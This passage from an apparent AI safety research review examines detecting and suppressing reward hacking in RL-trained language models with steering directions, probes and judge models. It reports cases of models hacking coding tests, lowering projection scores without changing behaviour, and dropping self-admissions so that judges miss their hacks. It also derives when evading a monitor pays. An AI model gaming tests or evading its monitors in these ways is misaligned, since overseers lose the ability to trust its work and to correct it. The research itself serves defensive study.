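F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The AUROC of 0.970 that Wu and Tang reported for their shortcut direction doesn't guarantee that the direction could route updates, especially early in training, when hacks are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, and a detector flags 45 of them along with 95 of the 950 other rollouts. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 32% (45/140), and its F0.5 is 0.37. This detector separates the two groups well and would have a high AUROC, yet about two-thirds of the rollouts it quarantines are clean.

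No reinforcement learning experiment has measured how much precision routing needs. Ward and colleagues' monitor in the arithmetic environment made no false alarms. Shilov and colleagues varied the rate of false alarms in their bilingual models, but they compared routing with filtering, which discards the flagged text. Routing's disadvantage in English shrank as the classifier got worse. But false alarms also removed useful training data from the filtered model, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that they were harmless.

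### A vampire direction that stopped hacking

In 2026, an independent researcher tested whether written pairs could supply the labels. The experiments used Qwen3-4B and a smaller version of the LeetCode environment from *Steering RL Training*, with about 32 rollouts per step instead of 256. The direction came from about 20 pairs, each with a cheating and a clean solution to a coding problem. Rollouts that matched the direction updated a quarantined LoRA adapter, which the researcher removed before testing.

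The first results looked excellent.

| Direction used for routing | Hack rate after removal |
|---|---|
| No routing | 0.323 |
| Random | 0.094 |
| Hacking against honest solving | 0.000 |
| Vampires against werewolves | 0.000 |

The vampire direction was a placebo and should not have worked, but it did because of a shortcut in the training. To make the model discover the loophole sooner, the researcher had added about four ready-made hacks to every batch for the first 30 steps. The model had written the other 28 or so rollouts, including all the honest solutions, so a direction could separate hacks from the rest by picking up any difference between the model's own writing and the added text.

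A comparison with a random direction alone would not have revealed the problem. The random direction suppressed hacking less than the hacking direction did, and that gap could have been mistaken for evidence that the pairs' content mattered. The comparison was also unfair, because the random direction lay outside the space in which the adapter operates, while the other two directions lay inside it.

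Adding as many ready-made honest solutions as injected hacks would have removed the most obvious clue. The researcher considers even that mix a poor substitute for ordinary GRPO, where hacks start out rare, and dropped the injected hacks.

### How well authored pairs sort real rollouts

For a fairer test, the researcher trained a model without injected hacks, so that all the rollouts to be sorted came from the model itself, and saved the first checkpoint at which it had produced both a hack and an honest solution. The test compared hand-written pairs with pairs the model generated by writing a cheating and a clean answer to the same prompt. Another direction, fitted to the true labels of rollouts, showed how well a direction could sort them when given the right answers.

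The table gives F0.5 scores on held-out rollouts. Each column shows the scores for directions measured at a different point, from the residual stream to the adapter's output.

| Source of the direction | Residual stream | Weight gradients | Inside the adapter | Adapter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vampire placebo | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Authored pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Self-generated pairs | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
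| True labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In the residual stream, authored pairs closed about a quarter of the gap between the placebo and the true labels. In the weight gradients, which routing has to sort, authored pairs did much worse than the placebo. Self-generated pairs beat the placebo at all four points, though by only 0.07 at two of them. They may do better because the model wrote both the pairs and the rollouts, so the direction doesn't have to carry over from a person's code to the model's.

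These scores probably overstate how well the pairs work, since the researcher tried many kinds, including philosophical and reasoning pairs, and reported the best, which were about coding. Code pairs also did better than more general ones, which is evidence against the hope that a writer could describe cheating in the abstract and use the resulting direction to detect it in Python.

Even the direction fitted to true labels reached only 0.69, so better pairs could solve only part of the problem. The table may also be noisy. At the adapter output, the direction from self-generated pairs scored 0.45 and the one from true labels scored 0.30, although a direction fitted to the right answers should normally do at least as well as one fitted without them.

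F0.5 may also be the wrong measure here. The detector in the earlier example scored 0.37 with 32% precision. A detector that flagged only 10.5% of hacks but never made a false alarm would get the same score, and it could be quite useful if low recall is as tolerable here as it was for GRAFT. Precision among the few highest-scoring rollouts would therefore be a better test of a direction than one combined score. However, the researcher reports that full training runs confirmed the negative result, and concludes that steering vectors are not precise enough to drive routing in a realistic environment.

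### Letting the starting weights do the sorting

The researcher then stopped flagging rollouts and tried to rely on absorption alone, which needs no threshold for sorting individual rollouts. Every rollout updated two LoRA adapters that started from different weights. One was initially oriented towards the difference between hacking and clean activations, and the other towards the opposite direction. If hacking was easier to learn from the first adapter's starting weights, that adapter might absorb most of the hacking before the other learned any.

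The algebra of LoRA shows how a starting point could have this effect. An adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the input. If g is the gradient at that output, the gradient for B is

∂L/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ

so an adapter learns more from inputs to which its A responds strongly. Suppose two adapters have A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1), both B matrices start at zero, and a hack produces the input (3, 1). The responses are 3 and 1. Each response counts once in the update to B and again when the adapter next processes the input, so after one small step their contributions are in the ratio 9 to 1. The first adapter has taken 90% of the learning.

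The method used, a variant of CorDA, uses activations on task data to choose the starting weights from the pretrained matrices. With both adapters active, the trained model hacked at a rate of 52.9%. Resetting the quarantined adapter to its starting weights lowered this to 19.5%, a relative drop of 63%, and the model still solved 17.2% of the problems.

A 63% reduction in hacking without any labelled rollouts would be valuable if the direction caused it, but a run with the sign reversed casts doubt on that. In that run, the researcher removed the adapter meant for clean solutions, and the finished model hacked at a rate of only about 0.22, while its solve rate was 0.15. If the direction had sorted the learning well, removing the wrong adapter should have left most of the hacking in place.

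The difference between 0.195 and 0.22 is too small to measure here. The held-out evaluations used 32 prompts, so a single answer changes the score by about 0.03. Even with 128 answers for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05. The researcher interprets the control as showing some effect of the sign, but the figures are equally consistent with no effect.

The algebra gives a reason to expect a weak effect. If A₂ were (−1, 0) instead of (0, 1), the two responses to the hack would be 3 and −3. The response is multiplied by itself, so the minus sign cancels and both adapters learn the same amount. Opposite signs can therefore separate the learning at the first step only if they also lead the adapters to start from different components of the weights.

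Using LoRA may also have made separation harder. In GRAFT, Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters localised behaviour less well than adapters made of extra neurons. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add together, so a rollout that trains both tends to teach them similar things. Extra neurons have their own inputs and hidden states, so two adapters made of them can specialise more easily. Contrastive starting weights might therefore work better in that kind of adapter, but this hasn't been tested.

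Removing either adapter also removes part of everything the model has learned, which may alone explain the drop. In Ward and colleagues' control, deleting an adapter after unsorted training left a hack rate of 22%, which is almost the same figure, though by coincidence. The researcher compared several other ways of setting the starting weights, but kept the whole adapter in those runs. The experiment lacks a control that trains two ordinary adapters and deletes one. It also lacks a control with starting weights derived from the vampire pairs.

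The runs were also short, at 30 steps for the contrastive method and 40 for the other starting weights, so the latter had longer to learn the loophole. Without injected hacks, a run this short probably had to start from a checkpoint that had already begun to hack. Removing an adapter would not remove any hacking already in that checkpoint's weights. The published figures have no error bars, and results in this environment can differ greatly from seed to seed.

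### Splitting each update instead of each rollout

A comment on the essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* proposes a different method, which nobody appears to have tested. It would split every training update in two using a "persona subspace", a set of directions associated with changes in a model's character. The part of the update at right angles to the subspace would go into the model's main weights, and the rest would go into a large LoRA adapter. If the subspace were the horizontal axis and an update were (3, 4), the main weights would receive (0, 4) and the adapter (3, 0).

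The experimenter could then track how fast the adapter grows and which training environments make it grow. A sudden increase might mean that an environment has a loophole. The experimenter could fix the loophole and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or otherwise discard the adapter at the end. As in GRAFT, the model could still learn whatever the reward favours, so training would not directly reward it for keeping hacks out of the subspace.

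The proposal avoids classifying rollouts, but it needs a subspace that contains most of what the model learns about hacking and little else. Removing the adapter would also remove anything useful inside the subspace, and would leave any hacking learned outside it. The comment suggests taking the subspace from existing interpretability work rather than from a few written pairs.

Results from supervised fine-tuning are discouraging. When Nadaf removed a persona subspace from the weight gradients, misalignment hardly changed, and Grant and colleagues' models still learned malice after they removed the "evil" component from the activation gradients. Both experiments discarded the component, whereas the proposal would let an adapter learn it. If absorption works, the adapter would supply the trait during training, which would put less pressure on the main weights to learn it by another route.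 The evidence from reinforcement learning is weakest on whether absorption works.

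## Does the direction still track the behaviour once training optimises against it?

The direction may stop tracking the behaviour once training optimises against it. When a low projection score earns reward, training reinforces anything that lowers the score, whether or not the behaviour changes. In one small GRPO experiment, penalising the score lowered it substantially, but a judge model detected no clear change in the behaviour.

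The vector in that experiment came from answers that a model generated under contrasting instructions, not from written pairs. The most reassuring evidence comes from Wu and Tang's written pairs, but they checked their directions only in models they had not trained against those directions.

### How an error in the direction grows

Suppose that activations have only two dimensions and that hacking lies along (1, 0). Hacking earns the reward, so the task reward also lies along (1, 0). The hacking direction estimated from a few pairs is 40 degrees off, at v = (0.77, 0.64).

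Represent the model by an arrow of length 1, which training can turn but not lengthen. Training maximises the arrow's component along (1, 0) minus λ times its projection on v, where λ is the size of the penalty. The best arrow points along

(1, 0) − λv

With λ = 1, this is (0.23, −0.64), or (0.34, −0.94) when scaled to length 1. About a third of the hacking remains, even though the projection score is now −0.34, which looks like the opposite of hacking.

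| Penalty, λ | Hacking | Sideways movement | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | −0.46 | 0.38 |
| 0.77 | 0.64 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | −0.94 | −0.34 |
| 1.31 | 0 | −1 | −0.64 |
| 2 | −0.38 | −0.92 | −0.89 |

The score reaches zero when λ equals the cosine between v and the true behaviour, here 0.77. Hacking reaches zero only when λ equals 1 divided by that cosine, or 1.31. Between those two values the score is zero or negative and the model still hacks.

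A worse estimate of the direction widens the gap between the score and the behaviour. For a noisy behaviour, the rough figures given earlier were a cosine of 0.68 with 20 pairs and 0.42 with five. A penalty just large enough to bring the score to zero would leave 73% of the behaviour with 20 pairs and 91% with five.

A larger penalty removes the hacking, and λ = 2 reverses it, but the arrow then points mostly sideways, along the error in v. With the length confound described earlier, moving sideways would mean writing less. If the error is sampling noise, the sideways movement has no such simple meaning, but it still happens. With a perfect direction, there would be no sideways movement. Any penalty below 1 would change nothing, and any penalty above 1 would reverse the arrow.

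Adding thousands of dimensions doesn't change these figures, because the best arrow always lies in the plane that contains the reward and v.

The reward also makes the error worse. At λ = 2, the intended objective is (1, 0) − 2 × (1, 0) = (−1, 0), but the actual one is (−0.53, −1.29). The two are about 68 degrees apart, even though v was only 40 degrees off. The reward cancels half of the intended penalty along the behaviour and none of the penalty along the error. At λ = 5, the angle is still 49 degrees.

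*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains more generally why the angle matters. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes the policy a point inside a shape with flat sides. A reward function is then a direction in which to move the point. If the training reward and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving the point to raise the training reward at first improves both. Once the point reaches a side, it can only slide along that side, which may raise the training reward while lowering the true one. A larger angle and longer training both make this more likely.

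Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which prevented the fall every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule needs an upper limit on the angle, and someone with a dozen written pairs has no good way to get one.

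A second direction that is not used in training is a more practical safeguard. Suppose a second set of pairs gives an estimate that is also 40 degrees off, but whose error lies in a third dimension: (0.77, 0, 0.64). After training with λ = 1, the penalised direction gives a score of −0.34 and the second gives +0.26, so the disagreement shows that hacking remains. The check fails if both sets have the same confound, which is a good reason to have different people write them. It also uses up pairs that could have improved the training direction, since averaging the two estimates would have cut the error to about 31 degrees.

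### What the arrow leaves out

In the arrow example, moving sideways reduces the reward. A real hack either passes the tests or doesn't, so a model could change the comments, length or style of a hack and keep the full reward. Lowering the score on the direction without hacking less may therefore sacrifice less reward than in the example.

In other ways the example is too pessimistic. It makes hacking the only source of reward, but in a coding environment an honest solution can earn as much. A penalty then only has to make hacks less rewarding than honest solutions, at least on problems the model can solve.

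The example also gives the behaviour a single direction. Sycophancy seems to have several, according to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026). The paper steered two finished models with vectors for general roles, which were not extracted with sycophancy in mind. These vectors were nearly at right angles to one built to control sycophancy (absolute cosines below 0.17), yet selected vectors for critical roles achieved 68–98% of that vector's effect. If steering along directions that a penalty doesn't cover can reduce sycophancy, then sycophancy can presumably also persist along those directions while the penalised score drops.

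### Penalising sycophancy under GRPO

A Stanford University course project tested what happens to a projection score during training. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on multiple-choice science questions in which the user states a wrong answer as their own belief. They derived the sycophancy vector from five pairs of instructions, using the persona-vector pipeline described earlier. Before this training, adding twice the vector to the model's activations raised its judged sycophancy from 4 to 90 out of 100, so the vector could cause the behaviour.

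The student compared three rewards. The first gave 1 for a correct answer. The second also subtracted a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how far the answer deferred to the user's belief. The third subtracted both that rating and the projection score, measured in standard deviations. The table shows the changes from the untrained model on 200 new questions, with the judge's rating on a scale of 0 to 100.

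| Reward | Judged deference | Projection score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −2.97 | −0.06 | +3.5 points |
| With judge penalty, seed 0 | −4.43 | +0.29 | +5.0 points |
| With judge penalty, seed 1 | −7.48 | +0.22 | +8.0 points |
| With judge and projection penalties | −1.69 | −2.76 | +0.5 points |

In both runs with the judge penalty, the two measures moved in opposite directions. These changes were statistically reliable but small. The projection score rose by only about a tenth of its standard deviation across the untrained model's answers (2.22).

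The disagreement between the vector and the judge doesn't show which measure was wrong. The instructions used to derive the vector mention flattery, praise and making the user feel validated, while the judge rated only deference to a stated belief. An answer that warmly acknowledges the user's view and then rejects it might score higher on the vector and lower with the judge.

Adding the projection to the penalty lowered the projection by 2.76, about 1.2 standard deviations, but didn't significantly change judged deference, which it was also meant to reduce. This resembles the middle rows of the arrow table, where the score has gone below zero but much of the behaviour remains.

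The sizes of the penalties probably contributed. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation raised the reward as much as lowering the judge's rating from 100 to 0 or turning a wrong answer into a correct one. The student didn't try other ratios, so a weaker projection penalty might have worked better.

The result is also less certain than it looks. The reported statistics imply a 95% range of roughly −5.5 to +2.1 for the change in judged deference. This range includes the −4.43 from one of the runs with only the judge penalty, so the experiment can't show that adding the projection made the result worse. The student trained the combined version with a single seed, and didn't try penalising the projection alone or a placebo direction.

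### Changing the text or changing the activations

A model can lower its projection score by writing different text or by processing the same text differently. To separate the two, the student ran the trained model's answers through both the original and the trained model. In the run the student checked with only the judge penalty, the projection had risen by 0.32 when measured in the original model and by 0.29 when measured in the trained one, so almost all of the change came from the text.

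With the combined penalty, the projection fell by 2.01 in the original model and by 2.76 in the trained one, so about a quarter of the fall in the trained model came from its changed weights. This is surprising because the student always computed the penalty from the original model's activations during training, so changing the trained model's own activations did not directly increase the reward. The extra fall was probably a by-product. The activations that represent a text also help produce the next word, so learning to write low-scoring text may have shifted them too.

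Computing the score with a frozen copy of the model prevents training from rewarding changed activations, but training can still reward text that happens to score low. Such text accounted for most of the fall in the score here.

### Does the direction itself move?

Wu and Tang checked whether reinforcement learning changes their directions. They fed the same sentence pairs to the original model, to a model trained without access to the tests, and to one that had learned to hack. For all three concepts, the directions from the trained models had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the originals. They conclude that directions from the original model remain valid for analysing the trained ones.

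The test doesn't establish that conclusion. A cosine of 0.99 shows that the model still represents those sentences, about support tickets and surveys, in almost the same way, but it doesn't show where the model's new outputs lie. In the three-pair example from the first section, v was (2, 1) and the midpoint between behaviour texts and clean texts was 6.5. Suppose training leads to a new kind of hack with the activation (1, 3). Its score is 5, which is below the midpoint, so it looks clean. Recomputing the direction from the same three pairs would still give (2, 1), with a cosine of exactly 1.

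The two trained models in this check also hadn't faced a penalty on the direction. One had no opportunity to hack, and the other was under no training pressure to hide its hacks. Only the models trained with the penalty, which still hacked in 15% to 25% of answers, could have shown the effect of optimising against the direction. Wu and Tang don't report the shortcut scores of those remaining hacks. Low scores would mean the models had learned to hack in a way the direction doesn't detect, while high scores would mean the penalty was too weak or too noisy.

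Their result is therefore compatible with the Stanford one. A model can keep reading old sentences as before while it learns to write new text on which the score does not match the behaviour. In the runs with only the judge penalty, the two measures diverged even though the trained model read its own answers almost exactly as the original model did.

Directions can change during training, however. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO on grade-school maths. In each model, Nabi computed a direction that separated 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.45 over the 28 layers, with a low of 0.17 around layer 15. The trained model's direction still separated the two sets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00.

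A perfect AUROC after training doesn't prove that the original direction still works, because it may belong to a new direction fitted to the trained model. The low cosine doesn't prove that the original has failed either, since many different directions can separate two groups that lie far apart. Within the original model, two ways of computing the direction gave vectors with an average cosine of 0.85, and both sorted the questions almost perfectly. Nabi didn't report how well the old direction sorts questions in the trained model, which anyone who computes a vector once and uses it throughout training needs to know.

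The direction may also partly represent mathematical wording, since vocabulary alone separated the two groups of questions with an AUROC of 0.99. Nabi tested only one small model, had no control over how its maker had trained it, and didn't measure how far unrelated directions had moved.

The choice of text might explain why Wu and Tang found so much more stability than Nabi did. Nabi's questions included the kind of maths problem the model had trained on, while Wu and Tang's sentences had nothing to do with coding. Training may change a model's activations most on text like its training data, in which case unrelated sentences would be the least likely to reveal a change. Recomputing the shortcut direction from pairs of honest and hacking solutions would be a better check.

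Training on hacks can also change what a model represents as deceptive, so a deception direction may stop responding to hacks even if the model was never penalised for activating that direction.

### A probe that kept working as a reward

A measure based on activations can still track behaviour after training optimises against it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false claims, using a reward based mainly on probes of the model's activations. Over 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the model dealt properly with a growing share of its false claims, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

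Using the probes to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections worked about equally well whether the probes read the activations of the original model or those of the trained one. Training had therefore not made the probes worse at ranking the attempts, though this comparison used only one seed.

The set-up differed from a penalty on a written direction in ways that should all help the probes keep tracking the behaviour. The probes learned from a large set of outputs that Gemini had labelled, and they could weight tokens differently instead of measuring one fixed direction. During training they ran on a frozen copy of the model. The reward also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so strange text that scored well on the probe would have received little reward.

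Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model found it easier to learn the behaviour than to evade the probe, but accept that further training might change this. Gemini supplied both the labels and the final judgements, so the evaluation couldn't detect whether the model had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that every reward based on activations must fail. Whether one fails depends on how closely the measure tracks the behaviour and whether the model has an easier way to raise its reward than learning the behaviour.

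### Can a model recover from steering?

Another possible problem with methods that add a vector while the model writes is that the model may overcome the vector. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while a vector steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a proper explanation, even though the vector was still active.

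Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. The other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in under 1%. Contrastive vectors made from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6% in Llama-3.3-70B. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart.

The model doesn't need to detect the vector to restart its answer; reading its own off-topic text is enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted more often than the steered model did (7.0–13.5% against 2–3%) and succeeded more often (about 95% against about 50%). It is harder to explain why, under steering, the text scored 54.5 for relevance after a natural restart, but only 30.4 when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length and 8.7 when they supplied nothing.

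These models had fixed weights, so their recovery differs from the compensation behind preventative steering. Recovery can't happen in supervised fine-tuning, where the responses are fixed, but it could matter in GRPO. If a few rollouts recover from steering away from hacking, training will reinforce whatever let them do so. Even a rate of 3.8% is about 40 times the rate of hacking from which the model learned the loophole under GRPO in the LeetCode environment.

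The comparison may not hold, though. The models recovered from visibly wrong text, but an honest attempt at a programming problem contains nothing to correct, so steering away from hacking might never prompt a restart.

Nobody has tested whether training under active steering makes recovery more common, though other changes do affect recovery. An instruction to stop and get back on track raised Llama-3.3-70B's recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

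It is also unclear whether larger models are generally harder to steer. McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between their models. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that contrastive activation addition became less effective as models grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion weights. Hao and colleagues, however, found that the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached the same peak effect as the 8-billion-weight one. The larger model's curve looked like the smaller one's stretched over a wider range of steering strengths, and its text degraded less at high strengths. The two findings would be consistent if larger models mostly need stronger steering.

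*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal test that suggests the opposite. The test used a vector for "owl" minus "hawk" to try to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author suspects that this is mostly because larger models store facts more redundantly, and that false facts are an unusually hard target. Reward hacking is more like a disposition than a fact, so the results from Hao and colleagues are probably a better guide to it.

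The experiments described so far that steered a model during reinforcement learning used models with at most about 8 billion weights, in which recovery is rare. Anyone steering a much larger model during training would have to find the usable steering strength again and check the rollouts for restarts as well as hacks.

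## Do labels, judges, prompts or regularisation protect training better?

Detectors trained on labelled reward hacks have so far protected models better than any direction from written pairs, but they need examples of the misbehaviour. A judge model needs only a description of it, and two recent methods need neither.

Most of this evidence comes from GRPO or similar reinforcement learning, but two of the comparisons below come from supervised fine-tuning. None of it uses authored pairs. Only Wu and Tang have compared a direction from short written pairs with one of these alternatives, a judge, in the same environment.

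### A benchmark with three seeds

*Steering RL Training*, by Aria Wong (posting as Ariahw), compares several monitors, meaning anything that labels rollouts as hacks or honest attempts. A penalty subtracts 3 from a flagged rollout's reward, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. Screening leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. Each pairing of a monitor with a penalty or screening ran for 200 steps on each of three seeds.

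A perfect monitor, which checks every answer against the true tests, cut the hack rate from 79% to about 0% with a penalty and to 0.9% with screening. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained with the loophole closed.

To test how accurate a monitor has to be, the researchers flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels at random. With 90% of the labels correct, the three runs trained with the penalty hacked in 15% of their answers on average. Only one of them had learned to hack, so it must have hacked in close to half of its answers.

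A linear probe trained on labelled hacks did better. Using it as a penalty kept the hacking rate at 0%, with at most three hacks in any run of about 51,000 rollouts, although the probe was only 80% accurate during training. When it was used for screening instead, the model hacked in one of three runs.

The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right about only half the rollouts during training, but it caught 85–95% of the hacks. Using it for penalties still gave some protection, but using it for screening failed in two of three runs. Both methods reduced coding skill much more than the probe did. Across the benchmark, models trained with more accurate monitors coded better (correlations of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening). At equal accuracy, screening reduced coding skill by about two points less than a penalty did, but four screening runs ended with hack rates above 20%, compared with one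 penalty run.

The monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training in the runs that ended in hacking, but barely changed in the others. During one failed run, answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was much less accurate. Too few runs ended in hacking to tell whether the loss of accuracy caused the hacking or resulted from it.

### When hacking pays despite a monitor

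The probe is better than its 80% accuracy suggests. When a model hardly ever hacks, almost all of a monitor's mistakes are false alarms, so accuracy is a poor measure of how many hacks it would catch. Whether hacking earns more reward than not hacking depends on both false alarms and missed hacks.

Let R be the share of hacks that the monitor flags, F the share of honest attempts that it flags, and p the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem. Compiling earns 0.5 and passing another 3, as in Wu and Tang's runs, so with a penalty of 3 the average rewards are

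hack: 0.5 + 3(1 − R)

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3(p − F)

Hacking therefore earns more whenever

p < (1 − R) + F

Hacking earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less often than the sum of the monitor's two error rates. If the monitor is 90% accurate and its errors are random, that threshold is 20%. The model's average success rate on these training problems also started at about 20%, so it is not surprising that one run escaped.

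The table shows the formula applied to monitors from a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The probe and judge error rates come from tests before training.

| Monitor | Hacks missed | False alarms | Hacking pays below a solve rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 10% | 10% | 20% |
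| Random errors, 70% accurate | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Probe trained on general deception data | 49% | 10% | 59% |
| Probe trained on labelled hacks | 8% | 6% | 13% |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 33% | 4% | 36% |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 13% | 5% | 18% |

A larger penalty can make up for a weak monitor. If the penalty is k times the reward for passing, hacking no longer raises expected reward once k reaches 1/(R − F). For the deception probe, k would have to be about 7 instead of 3.

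The formula assumes that a monitor's errors are random, but real errors are not. Training can shift the model towards hacks that the monitor misses, which lowers R. Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with artificial ones that made random errors and were equally or less accurate. The real monitors protected training no better, and often worse. False alarms can also help if they fall on rollouts that are close to hacking. *Steering RL Training* suggests this as a reason for its probe's success.

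### What ten seeds changed

The follow-up trained Qwen3-4B in the same coding environment for 400 steps, with ten seeds per condition. Screening with perfect labels failed in four of the ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and failed the true tests. Correct answers that overwrote the tests stayed in the update, so the model kept learning to overwrite them. The earlier runs may have missed this because they stopped at step 200 and used only three seeds, which would all succeed 22% of the time if four runs in ten fail.

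Most runs also hacked when the penalty came from the deception probe or from Qwen3 235B. The models trained against the probe ended up slightly worse at coding than the untrained model.

The probe trained on labelled hacks still worked. Wong and colleagues built it from the outputs of three runs that had learned to hack. When they reran those three seeds with the probe as a penalty, none hacked. The probe also suppressed hacking on seven new seeds, but the trained models' activations had shifted so that the same text scored 0.32 lower on the probe's 0-to-1 scale. According to an appendix, these runs used an easier set of problems that overlaps with the probe's training problems, so the result may overstate how well the probe works.

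In the runs with the deception probe, the model first wrote hacks that the probe already missed. Its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. The shift was largest at layer 22, the layer the probe used, and absent at layer 9. This could mean that the model then learned to evade the probe. But the researchers had chosen layer 22 because the probe worked best there, so any change in how the model represents deception might show up most clearly there.

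How the penalty varies with the score also matters. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score, up to twice the reward for passing, 40% of runs degenerated into trivial code, such as a function that returns its input, which solved nothing but scored low on the probe. Wu and Tang's penalty also rises with the score and can reach twice the reward, but their models kept solving problems. Anyone who reuses their method should still check for this failure. Screening avoided the shift in activations entirely, though the models could still learn hacks that the probe missed.

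*SimHack* (2026) analyses 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode problems and finds that when hacking takes off depends on the training settings and chance, as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. A simulator fitted to these runs predicted the onset of hacking under new settings with a median error of 11.3%, which was more accurate than an estimate from five real runs with those settings.

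Training on easier problems reduces hacking. Without any monitor, every run hacked on the standard problems, but only 60% of runs did on an easier set, which the model initially solved 49% of the time. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend easier data or a curriculum. The curriculum may be a mistake, because *SimHack* finds that ordering problems from easy to hard makes hacking worse.

### Why a labelled probe's success may not carry over to written pairs

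A linear probe and a behaviour direction both turn an activation into a score, but they are derived from different texts by different methods. The December probe was trained on code written by models that had already learned to hack. Its training data covered three versions of the loophole and varied the test function's name so that the probe couldn't rely on "run_tests". Written pairs contain none of this information.

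The fitting method also affects how well a direction separates hacks from honest answers. Suppose the two differ by 1 on average along each of two axes, one for tampering with tests and one for length. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the tampering axis and 3 on the length axis. A difference of means weights both axes equally, v = (1, 1), and reaches an AUROC of about 0.67. A classifier fitted to the labels can give length a ninth of the weight, which raises the AUROC to 0.77. This requires estimating how much scores vary along each axis, and a dozen pairs are too few for that in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Steering RL Training* tried both methods on its labelled data and chose the classifier.

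A score can also be easy to evade because of how it summarises a long answer. Wong and colleagues first tried linear probes that read the average activation or the last token, the two usual ways to compute a projection score. These probes were very sensitive to length, and models easily evaded them as answers grew longer. The final version uses a small network to pick out the most relevant tokens.

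Their medical chat environment gives the best idea of how well a contrast-based detector might work. The model answers patients' questions and earns partial credit for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests. A probe trained on labelled answers from this environment had an AUROC of 0.911. Another probe was trained on answers generated under system prompts that encourage sycophancy, much like the data used to derive persona vectors. It had an AUROC of only 0.65 and caught 18% of the hacks at a 10% false alarm rate.

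This weak probe could still be useful. The researchers lowered its threshold until it flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of other answers, used it to screen answers, and trained on easier questions. Hacking fell by 22.4 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points compared with undefended training. This is encouraging for written pairs, but part of the benefit came from the easier questions, and the researchers needed labelled answers from the same environment to choose the threshold. In another environment, where the model earned reward by filling biographies with invented facts, the same approach reduced hacking by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of hacks before training but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

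Someone with written pairs could set a threshold without labels by choosing one that flags the highest-scoring 5% of the original model's answers. If that model hacks in 0.09% of answers, nearly all of its answers are honest, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%. This doesn't show how many hacks the threshold would catch.

Labelling a small number of rollouts is a middle option between writing pairs and building a large labelled set. Meek and colleagues report that this is enough to find a direction for monitoring and steering, and that vectors from coding tasks also worked on reward hacking in ordinary language. Their models had fixed weights, so they did not test whether such a direction keeps working as training changes the weights.

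### How models get past a judge

Wong and colleagues tested four judges that were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

Under the Qwen judge, more hacks came with a written explanation after the code (29%, up from 5% without a monitor) or with labelled test printouts (21%, up from 5%). Each has a correlation of only about −0.03 with the judge's accuracy, although the researchers present them as tricks that fool the judge. The drop in comments admitting that the code is broken or incomplete is more telling. These comments appeared in 42% of hacks without a monitor and 6% with one, and the judge was more likely to catch hacks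 that had them (a correlation of 0.17). Training may have taught the model to leave out these admissions more than it taught the model to disguise its hacks.

A second judge is a poor check on the first. After training, the Qwen judge's accuracy had dropped by 43%, and three judges that weren't used in training did 30% to 34% worse. But a judge can work very well with the right settings. In the biography environment, a smarter judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier subjects, cut hacking by 86 points, while the original judge had not reduced it at all.

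### Inoculation prompts give mixed results

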